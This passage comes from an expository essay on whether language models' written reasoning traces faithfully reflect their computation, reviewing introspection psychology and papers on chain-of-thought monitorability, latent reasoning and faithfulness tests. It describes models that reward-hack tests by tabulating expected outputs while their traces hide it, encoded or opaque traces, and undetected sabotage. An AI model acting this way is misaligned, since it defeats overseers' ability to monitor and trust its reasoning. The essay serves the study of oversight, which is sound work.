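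Nisbett and Wilson also concede that the factor they varied may have been only one of several causes, so people who named a different one were not always wrong. They acknowledge that their studies do not rule out correct reports in all circumstances, for instance if someone coached people to pay attention to a decision and then interrupted them in the middle of it.

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed that last possibility into a theory, from 1980 onwards. They held that people can report what they are currently attending to, and that these reports are reliable if people speak during the task, or immediately after a short one, and say what is passing through their minds without explaining it. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 in their head might say "seven fours are 28, carry two". Saying this aloud adds little to the task, because the person was already thinking in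 words. Describing a mental image takes longer. Explaining *why* they carried the two is a separate task, and can change how they do the multiplication.

By this standard, most of Nisbett and Wilson's questions were bad. They asked people after the event why they had responded as they did, and people had never attended to the influences being tested. A shopper who never thought about an item's position, for example, has no memory of it to report.

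The conditions also limit what the theory can guarantee. Recognising a face or recalling a fact leaves little to report except the result, so even an honest and careful account will have gaps. Jonathan Schooler and colleagues also found in 1993 that thinking aloud made people worse at puzzles that depend on a sudden insight. But when Ericsson and others pooled 94 studies in 2011, they found that thinking aloud made hardly any difference to accuracy overall, whereas giving explanations did change performance.

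A trace resembles thinking aloud in its timing because the model writes it before the answer, which is an advantage over a justification requested afterwards. But Ericsson and Simon's case also depends on the claim that spoken words express thoughts the person is already attending to, which they supported with a theory of human memory. We can't assume that a model's words are related to its activations in the same way.

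Experiments on choice blindness avoid one weakness of the earlier studies, because the experimenter knows in each case that part of the explanation is false. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but three times per person they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. People noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time, or about a quarter when counting those who later said they had suspected something. In the other cases, people explained a choice they had not made, and some cited a feature, such as earrings, that only the face in their hand had.

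The earrings cannot have caused the choice, so the explanation must have come from looking at the photograph. Explanations of real choices may not come about in the same way. The swap replaced the chosen photograph with misleading evidence, which few people expect a researcher to do. Many of the faces were also similar, and the choice had no consequences. However, the researchers found that explanations of swapped and unswapped choices were much alike in detail, emotion and confidence, so a listener could not have used any of these to tell a true report from a false one.

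Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped the person recall the moment of choosing. Those people then noticed 80% of the swaps. This shows that they remembered their choice better, but they could still have been mistaken about what caused it.

### Five criteria

The histories of thermometry, psychological testing and research on human reports suggest five criteria for judging a representation without direct access to the original. Each criterion rests on an assumption, and an inaccurate representation can meet any one criterion. But the criteria tend to fail in different circumstances, so a representation that meets several is much better supported than one that meets the same criterion many times.

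1. There is a known causal route from the original to the representation. A program that prints each division as it performs it has such a route, and so does a thermometer. The assumption is that the route carries the feature of interest and little else. Regnault's mercury thermometers misled because heat expanded the glass as well as the mercury, by an amount that depended on the glass. For a trace, it is not enough that every word comes out of the computation, because that is equally true when a model recalls an answer and writes out a calculation. The route has to be one by which calculating and recalling would lead to different words.

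2. Methods with independent errors agree. Suppose two methods each answer a yes-or-no question about a computation, such as whether it used a certain number, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are wrong only about 6% of the time (4 out of 68). If they always make the same errors, they agree every time and are still wrong 20% of the time. The readers and observers in the counsellor experiment are a clear case of the second kind. They agreed at .89 about what affects liking, and the readers' reports correlated −.31 with the truth. Two people who judge a trace by how such problems are usually solved may agree for the same reason.

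3. The representation is right in cases where people know the original. The assumption is that the known cases resemble the unknown ones. Thermometers containing mercury, alcohol and water are all correct at the freezing and boiling points, where their makers set them, and differ by up to 24 degrees halfway between. In the counsellor experiment, someone who checked the women's reports only for intelligence would have trusted them about liking too. Researchers who study language models build test sets with known labels for this kind of check, and face the same question about how far the results extend.

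4. The representation supports correct predictions that an outsider could not have guessed. This is Nisbett and Wilson's standard for awareness, and researchers have adapted it to language models' predictions of their own behaviour. It assumes that the outsider lacks nothing except access to the process. Nisbett and Wilson give an example where that is false. A man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may only be repeating a general theory of why people enjoy parties, after checking that his six worst enemies had stayed away. An outsider without the guest list would guess less well, but the man still has no special access to why he enjoyed himself. The criterion can also mislead in the other direction, because a faithful account of an obvious method will contain nothing that an outsider could not have guessed.

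5. The representation changes correctly when someone changes the original. A thermometer should rise when the bath gets hotter, and a trace should change when the model solves a problem in a different way. This assumes that the intervention reaches the representation only through the feature of interest. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the coaching of pupils for intelligence tests. If the coaching improves their schoolwork as well as their scores, the test has responded to a real change. If only the scores improve, the coaching has affected the test and not the ability. An instruction to a model to "solve this by division" could work like the second kind of coaching, with division appearing in the text while the model recalls the answer as before. To rule this out, an investigator has to confirm the change in the computation by some means other than the trace.

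## Is written reasoning a description or a part of the process?

A model's written reasoning is part of its computation, because the model uses everything it has written so far to produce the next token. It isn't obvious that the reasoning also describes that computation, as readers assume it does.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop reading traces as English accounts of reasoning and study them as state, the information a process needs to continue. In chess, for example, the state is the position of the pieces. The players need it to continue, but nobody can tell from the position alone which moves led to it, because many different games can reach the same position.

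Levy and colleagues write the token-by-token procedure described earlier as a recursion. If S₀ is the user's question and M is the model with its random seed fixed, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end of the text. For the egg question, S₁ might be the question followed by "One", and S₂ the question followed by "One egg". The software normally keeps the activations from earlier tokens to save time, but it could throw them away and recompute exactly the same numbers from the text. In that sense the tokens are all that passes from one step to the next.

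One analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory returns to what it was when they came in. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results. They might also do several calculations in their head and write only the last result, or use abbreviations that nobody else would understand. An observer who read the board as an ordinary account of the person's thinking could easily misunderstand how they solved the problem.

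The analogy understates how much the model retains between tokens. While a model works on a new token, each layer can use what the layer below produced at every earlier token. In the analogy, a person five seconds into a visit could recall whatever they had worked out in the first five seconds of each earlier visit, but nothing from later in those visits unless it was on the board. The model in the two-primes example could have used a 5 in this way without writing it down. Anyone with the weights could recompute that 5 from the text, even though it doesn't appear there.

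### The Catalan examples

Levy and colleagues then replace the model with a simple program that lists the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. These numbers answer many counting questions, such as how many ways there are to arrange some pairs of brackets so that every bracket closes properly. (Three pairs give 5.) Each number comes from all the ones before it:

C₀ = 1, and Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀.

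The program takes the list so far, calculates the next number and adds it to the end. When the list is 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, it calculates

1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42.

The program needs those five numbers to get 42, but few people would call them an explanation of how it got 42. The list doesn't show the multiplications and additions, and a reader can't infer them from it. Another formula gives each Catalan number from the previous one alone: Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ × (4n − 2) ÷ (n + 1). A program that used it would calculate 14 × 18 ÷ 6 = 42 and print an identical list. If someone changed the written 2 to a 3 just before the last step, the original program would give 47 and the second program would still give 42.

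Anyone who took the list for the whole computation would be making what Levy and colleagues call the misconception of completeness. The list may not even contain every result. A program could work out two numbers at each step and write only the second, in which case its list would be 1, 5, 42. (The paper gives this program's intermediate values as 1, 2 and 5, which seems to be a slip.)

Their other example concerns what the numbers mean. Suppose a program writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step it subtracts 10 from every number on the list, calculates the next Catalan number, and adds 10 before writing it down. At the end it subtracts 10 from the last number and reports 42. It works just as well as the original, but a reader who takes the 15 literally will think there are 15 ways to arrange three pairs of brackets. This is the misconception of shared meaning, the assumption that a machine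 uses written symbols with the meanings people give them.

The list with 10 added meets the structural standard used earlier as well as the original does, because its numbers feed into each other in the same way. Only the reader's interpretation is wrong. A careful reader would notice a problem, because the usual formula applied to 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24 gives 1,002 instead of 52. A code would be much harder to detect if the text also made sense when read normally.

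Levy and colleagues suggest that even a sentence like "I need to reconsider this approach" could be code for something else. They don't show that any model uses it that way, and they acknowledge that training on huge amounts of ordinary text may bias models towards using words in their ordinary senses. The Catalan examples prove that a trace can be useful without being complete or readable, but they don't show how often real traces are like that. Levy and colleagues nevertheless state flatly that reasoning tokens "are not a faithful explanation", although much of the evidence they cite shows only that traces are sometimes unfaithful.

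Other researchers treat the two problems as measurable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate scores for coverage (whether a trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and legibility (whether a person can follow it). *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) likewise separates traces that lack the relevant information from traces that contain it in a form that is hard to understand.

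### Why long reasoning has to go through the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, start from the same mechanism and are more hopeful about what people can learn from traces. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of operations one after another.
2. Information inside the network moves only from earlier layers to later ones, even when it passes from one token to the next. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom.
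3. A chain of dependent operations that is too long for one pass must therefore go through the trace.
4. Some tasks require such a chain.
5. On those tasks, the trace contains information that the model uses to reach its answer.
6. Training on human text gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do, so by default people can understand this information.

The first three points follow from the design of the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all leading language models. A model with 60 layers can apply at most 60 layers in sequence before it writes a token, however long the question is. Writing 100 tokens raises that limit to about 6,000.

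Some tasks that appear to need a long chain of steps can be done with a short one. A network can add 64 numbers in six rounds instead of 63 steps by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for scrambling a number 1,000 times with a cryptographic hash function, where each output is the next input. The egg problem has only three dependent steps, which could easily fit into one pass. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that a model used its text to get 135 cents.

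Korbak and colleagues accept this limit. They distinguish between a model needing to think out loud and merely tending to, and they regard the tendency as less reliable because a model that doesn't need the text could do the important part of its reasoning elsewhere. They think many of the most serious kinds of misconduct, such as sabotage that avoids detection, would probably require long reasoning, but they leave open whether all of them would.

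A computation can also pass through the written tokens without the tokens meaning what they say in English. The program that adds 10 to every Catalan number has to carry its results in the written list, but the list still misleads anyone who reads it normally. Only the last point of the argument rules this out, and unlike the first three, it is a generalisation about how current models behave. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could conceivably give its tokens meanings that nobody can decode. They also warn that more reinforcement learning might weaken the habit of writing legible English, because this training rewards correct answers and not clear prose.

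There is still a fairly good case for reading a trace in its ordinary meaning. Levy and colleagues point out that an elaborate code would either go against the patterns a model learned from ordinary text or require extra computation that its training doesn't favour. The two papers therefore agree about the mechanism and the main reason to expect readable traces, but disagree about what a reader should presume before testing a particular model. Even on Korbak and colleagues' presumption, the trace for a hard task needs to contain only some of the reasoning, and any part short enough to fit within the forward passes can be left out.

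### Parallel computation

Barez and colleagues doubt that steps written one after another can match a computation in which many things happen at once, even if the model uses words in their ordinary senses. In one of their examples, a model finding the square root of 144 still answers 12 after someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its trace. When something blocks one of a model's routes to an answer, another can take over, which researchers call the Hydra effect. Barez and colleagues conclude that a single narrative leaves out the other routes, and that putting the computation into steps necessarily reorders what depends on what.

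The second conclusion seems too strong. People often describe simultaneous events in sequence, as in a report of a football match, and "I recalled the answer and also calculated it" would accurately describe two parallel routes. A short trace is bound to omit most of what happened in parallel, but it doesn't have to misstate any of it. Barez and colleagues themselves say that a trace can give enough insight for a particular purpose without matching the internal computation one to one.

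Besides, the parallel work they describe happens largely within forward passes. The process is sequential by construction from one token to the next, and some evidence suggests that larger written steps also depend on each other in sequence. Li and colleagues, whose study of models that reason in vectors was mentioned earlier, also trained three ordinary models to write out solutions to school mathematics problems. They divided each solution into at most six steps, altered the model's internal state at the end of one step, and measured how much this changed its probabilities for the correct answer at each later step. The effect was usually strongest on the next step, and in all three models at least 60% of the measured influence was between nearby steps. The models were small, with at most about 4 billion weights, and had learned from short solutions, so the steps written by leading reasoning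 models may follow this sequential pattern less closely.

Another reply is that it doesn't matter whether the written reasoning matches the computation. A model might reach a diagnosis by copying it from a similar case in its training and then give textbook reasons for it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor could use those reasons to check the diagnosis, but worry that the reasons would hide systematic errors in how the model decides. The reply seems right for someone who only wants to know whether this diagnosis is correct, but it doesn't help predict whether the model will make the same diagnosis for the next patient.

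### Traces without meaning

If a trace works as state, it might help the model even when it means nothing to a reader. An early version of this idea replaced the reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. As Barez and colleagues report, Jacob Pfau and colleagues found in 2024 that filler tokens let models solve some problems they had previously failed, particularly after detailed training. Other researchers improved performance on several tasks with special "pause" tokens.

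Dots can help because every extra token, whatever it is, gives the model another set of activations to work with. This allows more parallel computation but doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent operations. The dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. The filler experiments are therefore compatible with Korbak and colleagues' argument. They show that some of the benefit of a longer text may have nothing to do with its content, so higher accuracy with a trace doesn't prove that the model used the written steps.

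In 2025, Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained models on traces that looked like reasoning but were irrelevant or corrupted. According to Barez and colleagues, these models performed about as well as models trained on correct traces. Levy and colleagues cite the same work to show that a model can write irrelevant reasoning and still answer accurately.

These experiments show that what the Catalan examples describe can happen in real networks, which can benefit from text whose ordinary meaning doesn't help. But someone has to train such a model deliberately, on examples whose traces don't fit the problems, so using the content of those traces would not have improved its answers. A model trained on sound solutions can benefit from using the written numbers, and may well do so. An irrelevant trace also could not help with a task that needs a long chain of results, unless the model had encoded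 those results in it. Experiments that change the words in a trace can test whether the answers of ordinary reasoning models depend on them.

### The trace at three levels of detail

Part of this disagreement goes away when each side states its level of detail. At the level of tokens, the trace of an ordinary transformer is a complete record of the state it carries forward, because the model only adds tokens and the finished text therefore contains every earlier state. With the question and the weights, an investigator could recompute every activation. But any text the model generates is a complete record in this sense, including a row of dots or the list of Catalan numbers with 10 added.

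The text itself can convey almost none of the detail in a model's individual activations. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits of information, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072. One layer's output for that token takes up 128,000 bits if it consists of 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each.

People who read traces mostly care about intermediate results, and neither the network's design nor the length of the text settles whether a trace is faithful about those. In the line "17 × 20 = 340", the "17 × 20" is a claim about how the model got 340. The model can use the 340 in later steps whether or not that claim is true.

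When a model writes "17 × 20 = 340", the expression "17 × 20 =" is part of the input to the forward pass that produces the result, so it can work as an instruction. If the model multiplies 17 by 20 because of that text, the text both describes the calculation correctly and helps cause it. A reason written after the result can't have helped cause it. Writing the expression first doesn't guarantee that the model uses it this way, since the model may have already computed the answer.

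Levy and colleagues see a tension between these roles. The most efficient state might be opaque to people, and a clear English narrative might leave out information the model needs. The tension is mild in the Catalan case. The program would have to write more if it printed every multiplication, but the list would still contain what it needs for the next step. Some evidence also suggests that training can ease the tension in language models. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a training objective that made traces more informative about models' behaviour, and connects this to gains in faithfulness. It leaves open how well the gains survive further training.

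### Reasoning outside the text

Even the token-level guarantee depends on how the model works. Li and colleagues studied two methods of latent reasoning, in which a model carries out intermediate steps as vectors instead of words. Coconut feeds the last layer's output straight back in as the next input, without choosing a token. CODI trains a model to match its internal states at certain points to those of a model that reasons in words. The vectors can carry far more information from step to step than a token can, and no text records them.

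In the written solutions, influence mostly passed from one step to the next, but in the latent ones it often skipped steps, sometimes going from an early vector straight to the final one. Investigators can still test a latent model by intervening on its vectors, but they have no written account to check the results against. When Li and colleagues set one of six vectors to zero, several models changed 10 to 20% or more of their answers to mathematics problems, while on common-sense questions the figure mostly stayed below 10%.

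Recurrent depth, or looping, is a less drastic change. A looped transformer runs a token through some of the same layers several times before producing the next token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the alarm after *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used a new design of this sort in its Astra model. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

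Looping by itself does not break Levy and colleagues' recursion, because everything that passes between steps can still be recomputed from the tokens. It does let more computation fit into each step. If a model with 60 layers goes through all of them four times, it can carry out a chain of 240 operations without writing out intermediate results. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, looping has not raised the limit on the length of these chains very much.

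Traces may be getting shorter for a reason other than looping. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, argues that more capable models make fewer mistakes and go back over their work less, so they need to write less. Shorter traces would be harmless if the missing text consisted of false starts, but would matter more if models were doing work internally that they used to do in writing.

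A study that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggests that models are getting better at reasoning without a written trace. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low et al., 2026) found that models do this better when their base model, the network before any specialised training, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the correlation. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress for the whole industry, so developers are likely to keep lowering it.

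Wang, Low and colleagues also found that some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without a trace, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its trace contains. They call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how much people can learn from traces, but they expect traces to become less informative as models become more intelligent.

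The two findings weaken different parts of Korbak and colleagues' argument. As models do more without writing, fewer tasks force their reasoning into the text. Models' growing control over their traces also makes it less safe to assume that the reasoning they do write will read as people expect. Neither finding shows that today's traces are false, because a model that could have answered without a trace may still use the one it writes. But a task being hard for people is no longer enough to show that a model needed its trace. To rely on the necessity argument, an investigator has to show that the same model fails the task when it can't write anything down.

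## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

When a model writes "so the total is 135 cents", the "so" implies that the earlier steps helped to produce the total. Investigators can test this by deleting, altering or replacing part of the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. They don't need to know which activations represent the price of an egg. These tests usually take less work than the interchange interventions described earlier, and some can be run on models whose weights are secret. But they show only whether the text influences the answer, and text can do that without describing how the model reached it.

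### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish a prompt P, a trace C and an answer A. They argue that whatever in the prompt bears on the answer should reach it through the trace, not by a shortcut around it. On their view, a faithful trace meets three conditions:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
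- Necessity: A depends causally on C.

The entropy H(A | C) measures how uncertain someone who knows the trace would still be about the answer. It is 0 if the trace determines the answer, and 1 bit if the trace leaves two equally likely answers. I(P; A | C) is how much this uncertainty falls when the person also learns the prompt. Necessity, unlike the other two conditions, can't be established from transcripts alone.

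A trace can be necessary without being sufficient or complete. Suppose the egg trace contains only "five eggs cost 125 cents", and the model takes the price of the bag from the question. Changing 125 to 150 changes the answer from 135 to 160, so the trace is necessary. But someone who saw only the trace could not work out the total, so it is not sufficient, and they could learn more about the total from the question, so it is not complete.

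A trace can be complete, in a rather empty sense, without being sufficient or necessary. Suppose a model writes a paragraph about coins and then picks heads or tails at random. The trace is complete because nothing predicts the pick, so the prompt adds no information about it beyond what is in the trace.

Sufficiency alone is harder to arrange. By definition,

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C),

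and entropies like these are never negative. If the trace leaves no uncertainty about the answer, the prompt has none to remove. A perfectly sufficient trace is therefore always complete, although Jia and colleagues call the three conditions logically independent.

Jia and colleagues use a separate model to measure sufficiency, so a trace can count as sufficient even when it is incomplete and unnecessary. Suppose the egg trace arrives at 135, but the prompt includes a professor's guess of 140, and the model answers 140 whatever it has written. Another model that reads only the trace will confidently predict 135, so the trace counts as sufficient. It is incomplete because the guess influenced the answer without passing through the trace, and unnecessary because changing the trace would not change the answer.

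A trace can also be sufficient and complete but unnecessary. If the model recalled all three numbers in the egg problem, the trace still contains the full answer. Any trace that ends by stating the answer is sufficient, regardless of what comes before.

### Testing the measures

Jia and colleagues measure completeness and necessity partly by blocking. They stop the answer's tokens from drawing directly on the prompt, or on the trace, and compare the probabilities of the possible answers with and without the block. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

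KL-DE = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

KL-Nec = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

A high KL-DE suggests that the model takes a shortcut from the prompt to the answer, and a high KL-Nec suggests that the answer relies on the trace. A second pair of measures uses gradients to show how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each token, and what share of that sensitivity comes from the prompt or the trace.

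To check the measures, the researchers added hints to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and kept the cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. Four other language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces did, compared with 54.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's. The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but KL-Nec wrongly rated it as less faithful because removing the trace changed its answers less. This is possibly because the hint was still in the prompt, so a model that had openly followed it in the trace could follow it again without the trace.

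This validation is fairly weak because, with only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. Jia and colleagues also found that KL-DE behaves erratically when a model is almost certain of its answer, which is common after training.

The block is also limited to the direct path from prompt to answer. The model computed its activations at the trace's tokens while it had access to the prompt, so those activations can carry a hint forward even if the trace never mentions it. KL-DE would not count this as a shortcut.

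An experiment on training supports the measures somewhat better. Jia and colleagues rewarded a model for fixing faulty programs so that they passed a set of visible tests. The model learned to cheat by listing the expected outputs in a table. After ordinary training, its traces almost never mentioned the table. When only the trace's tokens could contribute directly to changes in the weights, the model still cheated, but its traces usually showed the table. Of the five training methods the researchers compared, the three that made the cheating more visible also reduced the gradient measure of the shortcut.

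### Direct and indirect effects

A hint can influence an answer directly and through the trace at the same time. Mediation analysis, a method from the study of causal inference, estimates how much goes each way. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, apply it to hints. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with a hint, c the trace the model writes for x, and cₕ the trace it writes for xₕ. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then averaged over questions

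natural direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

natural indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

Investigators measure the direct effect by adding the hint while keeping the original trace, and the indirect effect by leaving the hint out but substituting the trace that the hint produced. A model would rarely produce either combination by itself, but an investigator can put any trace after any question.

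Suppose the probabilities of the hinted answer are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Original trace | Altered trace |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Hint | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The direct effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, and the indirect effect is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The total effect, with both the hint and the altered trace, is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, but the direct and indirect effects add up to 0.75.

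They don't add up because the hint adds less when the altered trace has already made the hinted answer likely. It adds 0.25 with the original trace but only 0.20 with the altered one. The altered trace adds 0.50 without the hint and 0.45 with it. One could therefore say that 71% of the total effect passes through the trace (0.50 out of 0.70), using the change measured without the hint, or 64% (0.45 out of 0.70), using the change measured with it.

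In this example, most of the hint's influence passes through the written steps. That could be true even if the steps never mention the hint, as Zaman and Srivastava found in several models.

The overlap can be much larger. Suppose the hint alone raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, the altered trace alone does the same, and both together also raise it to 0.90. The direct, indirect and total effects are then all 0.80. An investigator who started with both and removed only one would see no change, and might wrongly conclude that the removed one had no influence.

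### Cutting and corrupting the text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the basis for many current tests, reports tests of a model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's traces averaged four sentences. The researchers cut each trace short after every sentence and asked the model for an answer. The answer with no trace differed from the answer with the full trace more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

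They also had a language model insert a mistake into one sentence of the trace, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't among the choices, so it picked 4.67%, one of the two closest. The two tests gave very similar results about which sets of questions made the model rely on its trace.

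Reliance on the trace poorly predicted whether the trace improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing a trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet reliance was second-highest on this set. The trace must have changed many answers, but made about as many wrong as it corrected.

Two other tests checked whether the model used the text in hidden ways. Replacing the trace with dots gave no gain in accuracy, unlike in the specially trained models mentioned earlier, so extra tokens alone did not explain the trace's benefit. Rewording the trace left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. On seven of the eight sets, writing a trace changed the answer less often for the 175-billion-weight model than for one with 13 billion. These models predate today's reasoning models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Lanham and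 colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out how the model reasoned, so they could not decide how much each test should count.

### Unlearning a step

A model can still use a fact, such as "copper conducts electricity", after someone deletes it from the trace, because the fact is also stored in the weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the weights. They split a trace into sentences and, for each sentence separately, adjust the model until the sentence's content becomes less likely. They then ask the altered model the same question and have it answer without a trace. They count the trace as faithful if unlearning any one of the sentences changes the answer.

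Across four models and four sets of questions, between 22% and 71% of traces passed the unlearning test. A test that inserted mistakes into the text, as Lanham and colleagues had done, identified fewer faithful traces in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Unlearning a step rarely changed a model's answers to other questions and had almost no effect on its score on a general test of knowledge.

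Accidental changes still matter, because one changed answer is enough for a trace to pass. If unlearning a sentence had a 3% chance of changing an answer by accident, a five-sentence trace with no real connection to the answer would have a 14% chance of passing.

A trace that fails the test isn't necessarily unfaithful either. Tutek and colleagues point out that the unlearning may not have worked, or the model may have had several valid ways to reach the answer, so they treat their percentages as lower bounds.

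A more basic difference between unlearning and the other tests is that the altered model answers without a trace. The test therefore shows whether the model uses the *content* of a step when it answers directly, and a model could pass even if it never drew on anything it had written. The test also covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace, which excludes the cases where writing clearly mattered. So it is better evidence that a trace describes a computation than that the trace takes part in one.

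### Early and late steps

The steps of a trace may differ greatly in how much they matter. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and measure how far the model's preference for the correct answer falls. If M is the margin between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one, their measure is

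100 × (M with the clean trace − M with the corrupted trace) ÷ |M with the clean trace|.

A margin that falls from 4 to 1 gives 75, and one that rises from 4 to 6 gives −50.

Ye and colleagues report that the influence of steps peaks 70 to 85% of the way through a trace and then declines. Their detailed results vary more, with listed peaks between 63% and 100% across three models and three tasks. On a logic task, influence peaked at the last step in two of the models, so there was no decline.

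The design itself could also produce a decline. When an investigator corrupts step 10 of 12 and deletes the last two, nine correct steps remain. A small effect might mean that the model ignores step 10, or that the first nine steps already contain enough information to reach the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

The strangest result came from Gemma-2-9B, which got 99% of the logic problems right but scored −52.5, meaning that corrupting its trace made it more confident of the correct answer. The trace clearly influenced the model, but not in the way its content would suggest.

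### Two similar sentences

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance without editing anything. They stop a trace just before the step, have the model finish 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. They then do the same from just after the step. The step's importance, which researchers in reinforcement learning call its advantage, is the difference:

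A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here s is the text before the step and a is the step. V(s) is the probability of reaching the original answer from s, and Q(s, a) is that probability after the step is added. Macar and colleagues' study of blackmail compared continuations in a similar way.

In one trace for a geometry problem, the model writes that it may have made an error in setting up the problem. Eighty-five steps later, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The two sentences have similar wording, and both read like routine checking. The first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. The second raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%, because one of point A's coordinates did have the wrong sign.

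Fifty runs give only a rough estimate. If the true chance is 50% both before and after a step, the two estimates will often differ by 10 percentage points through luck, and some traces have hundreds of steps where this can happen. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting shifts and combine the runs from neighbouring steps. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 10 points. Of the steps that qualified using half of the runs, 97 to 99% also qualified using the other half.

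By this standard, only about 2% of steps were consequential when Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, solved mathematics problems with its thinking mode off. The share was lower with thinking mode on. The other steps may still have helped, since ten steps that each added 5 percentage points could take a model from 50% to 100% without any of them counting as consequential.

A step can also be necessary but have no measured importance. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression part by part. If the model is good enough to succeed from any point in the trace, no step changes its chance of success, even though it may need the result of each step. They measure a step's importance relative to what the model would probably have written otherwise.

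With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to respond. But each of the 50 runs included the rest of the written reasoning. A high chance of success at the start shows that the model reliably solves the problem, and it may need the written reasoning to do so.

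The method also makes hint tests more informative. Du and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on 100 accounts of personal disputes. Most readers had judged the writer of each account to be in the wrong, but the prompt sometimes included a cue that the writer was not in the wrong. Without the cue, 58% of responses contained a consequential step. With it, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. In most cases the cue seems to have determined the answer before the reasoning began.

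### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Du and colleagues asked four language models, the largest with 32 billion weights, to rate the importance of every step from the text alone. They also trained versions of these models, called critics, on examples where the importance of steps had been measured. They scored the original models and the critics on how well they ranked consequential steps above the others. A random ranking scores about 0.02 and a perfect one scores 1. The measurements are noisy, so even a ranking based on half of the actual runs scores only about 0.6, which is a realistic ceiling.

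| | Responses with a correct answer | Responses with an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.065 to 0.10 | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| Ceiling | 0.51 to 0.64 | about 0.6 |

The best untrained judge scored only a ninth to a sixth of the ceiling. Training helped most when the answer was wrong, perhaps because the consequential step in those responses is often the easily spotted one that states the answer. The critics did much worse on correct responses, where a consequential step is more likely to be a real discovery.

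Larger untrained judges did better than smaller ones, so today's strongest models might do better still. But the trained critics hardly improved with size, which suggests that much of the information is not in the text.

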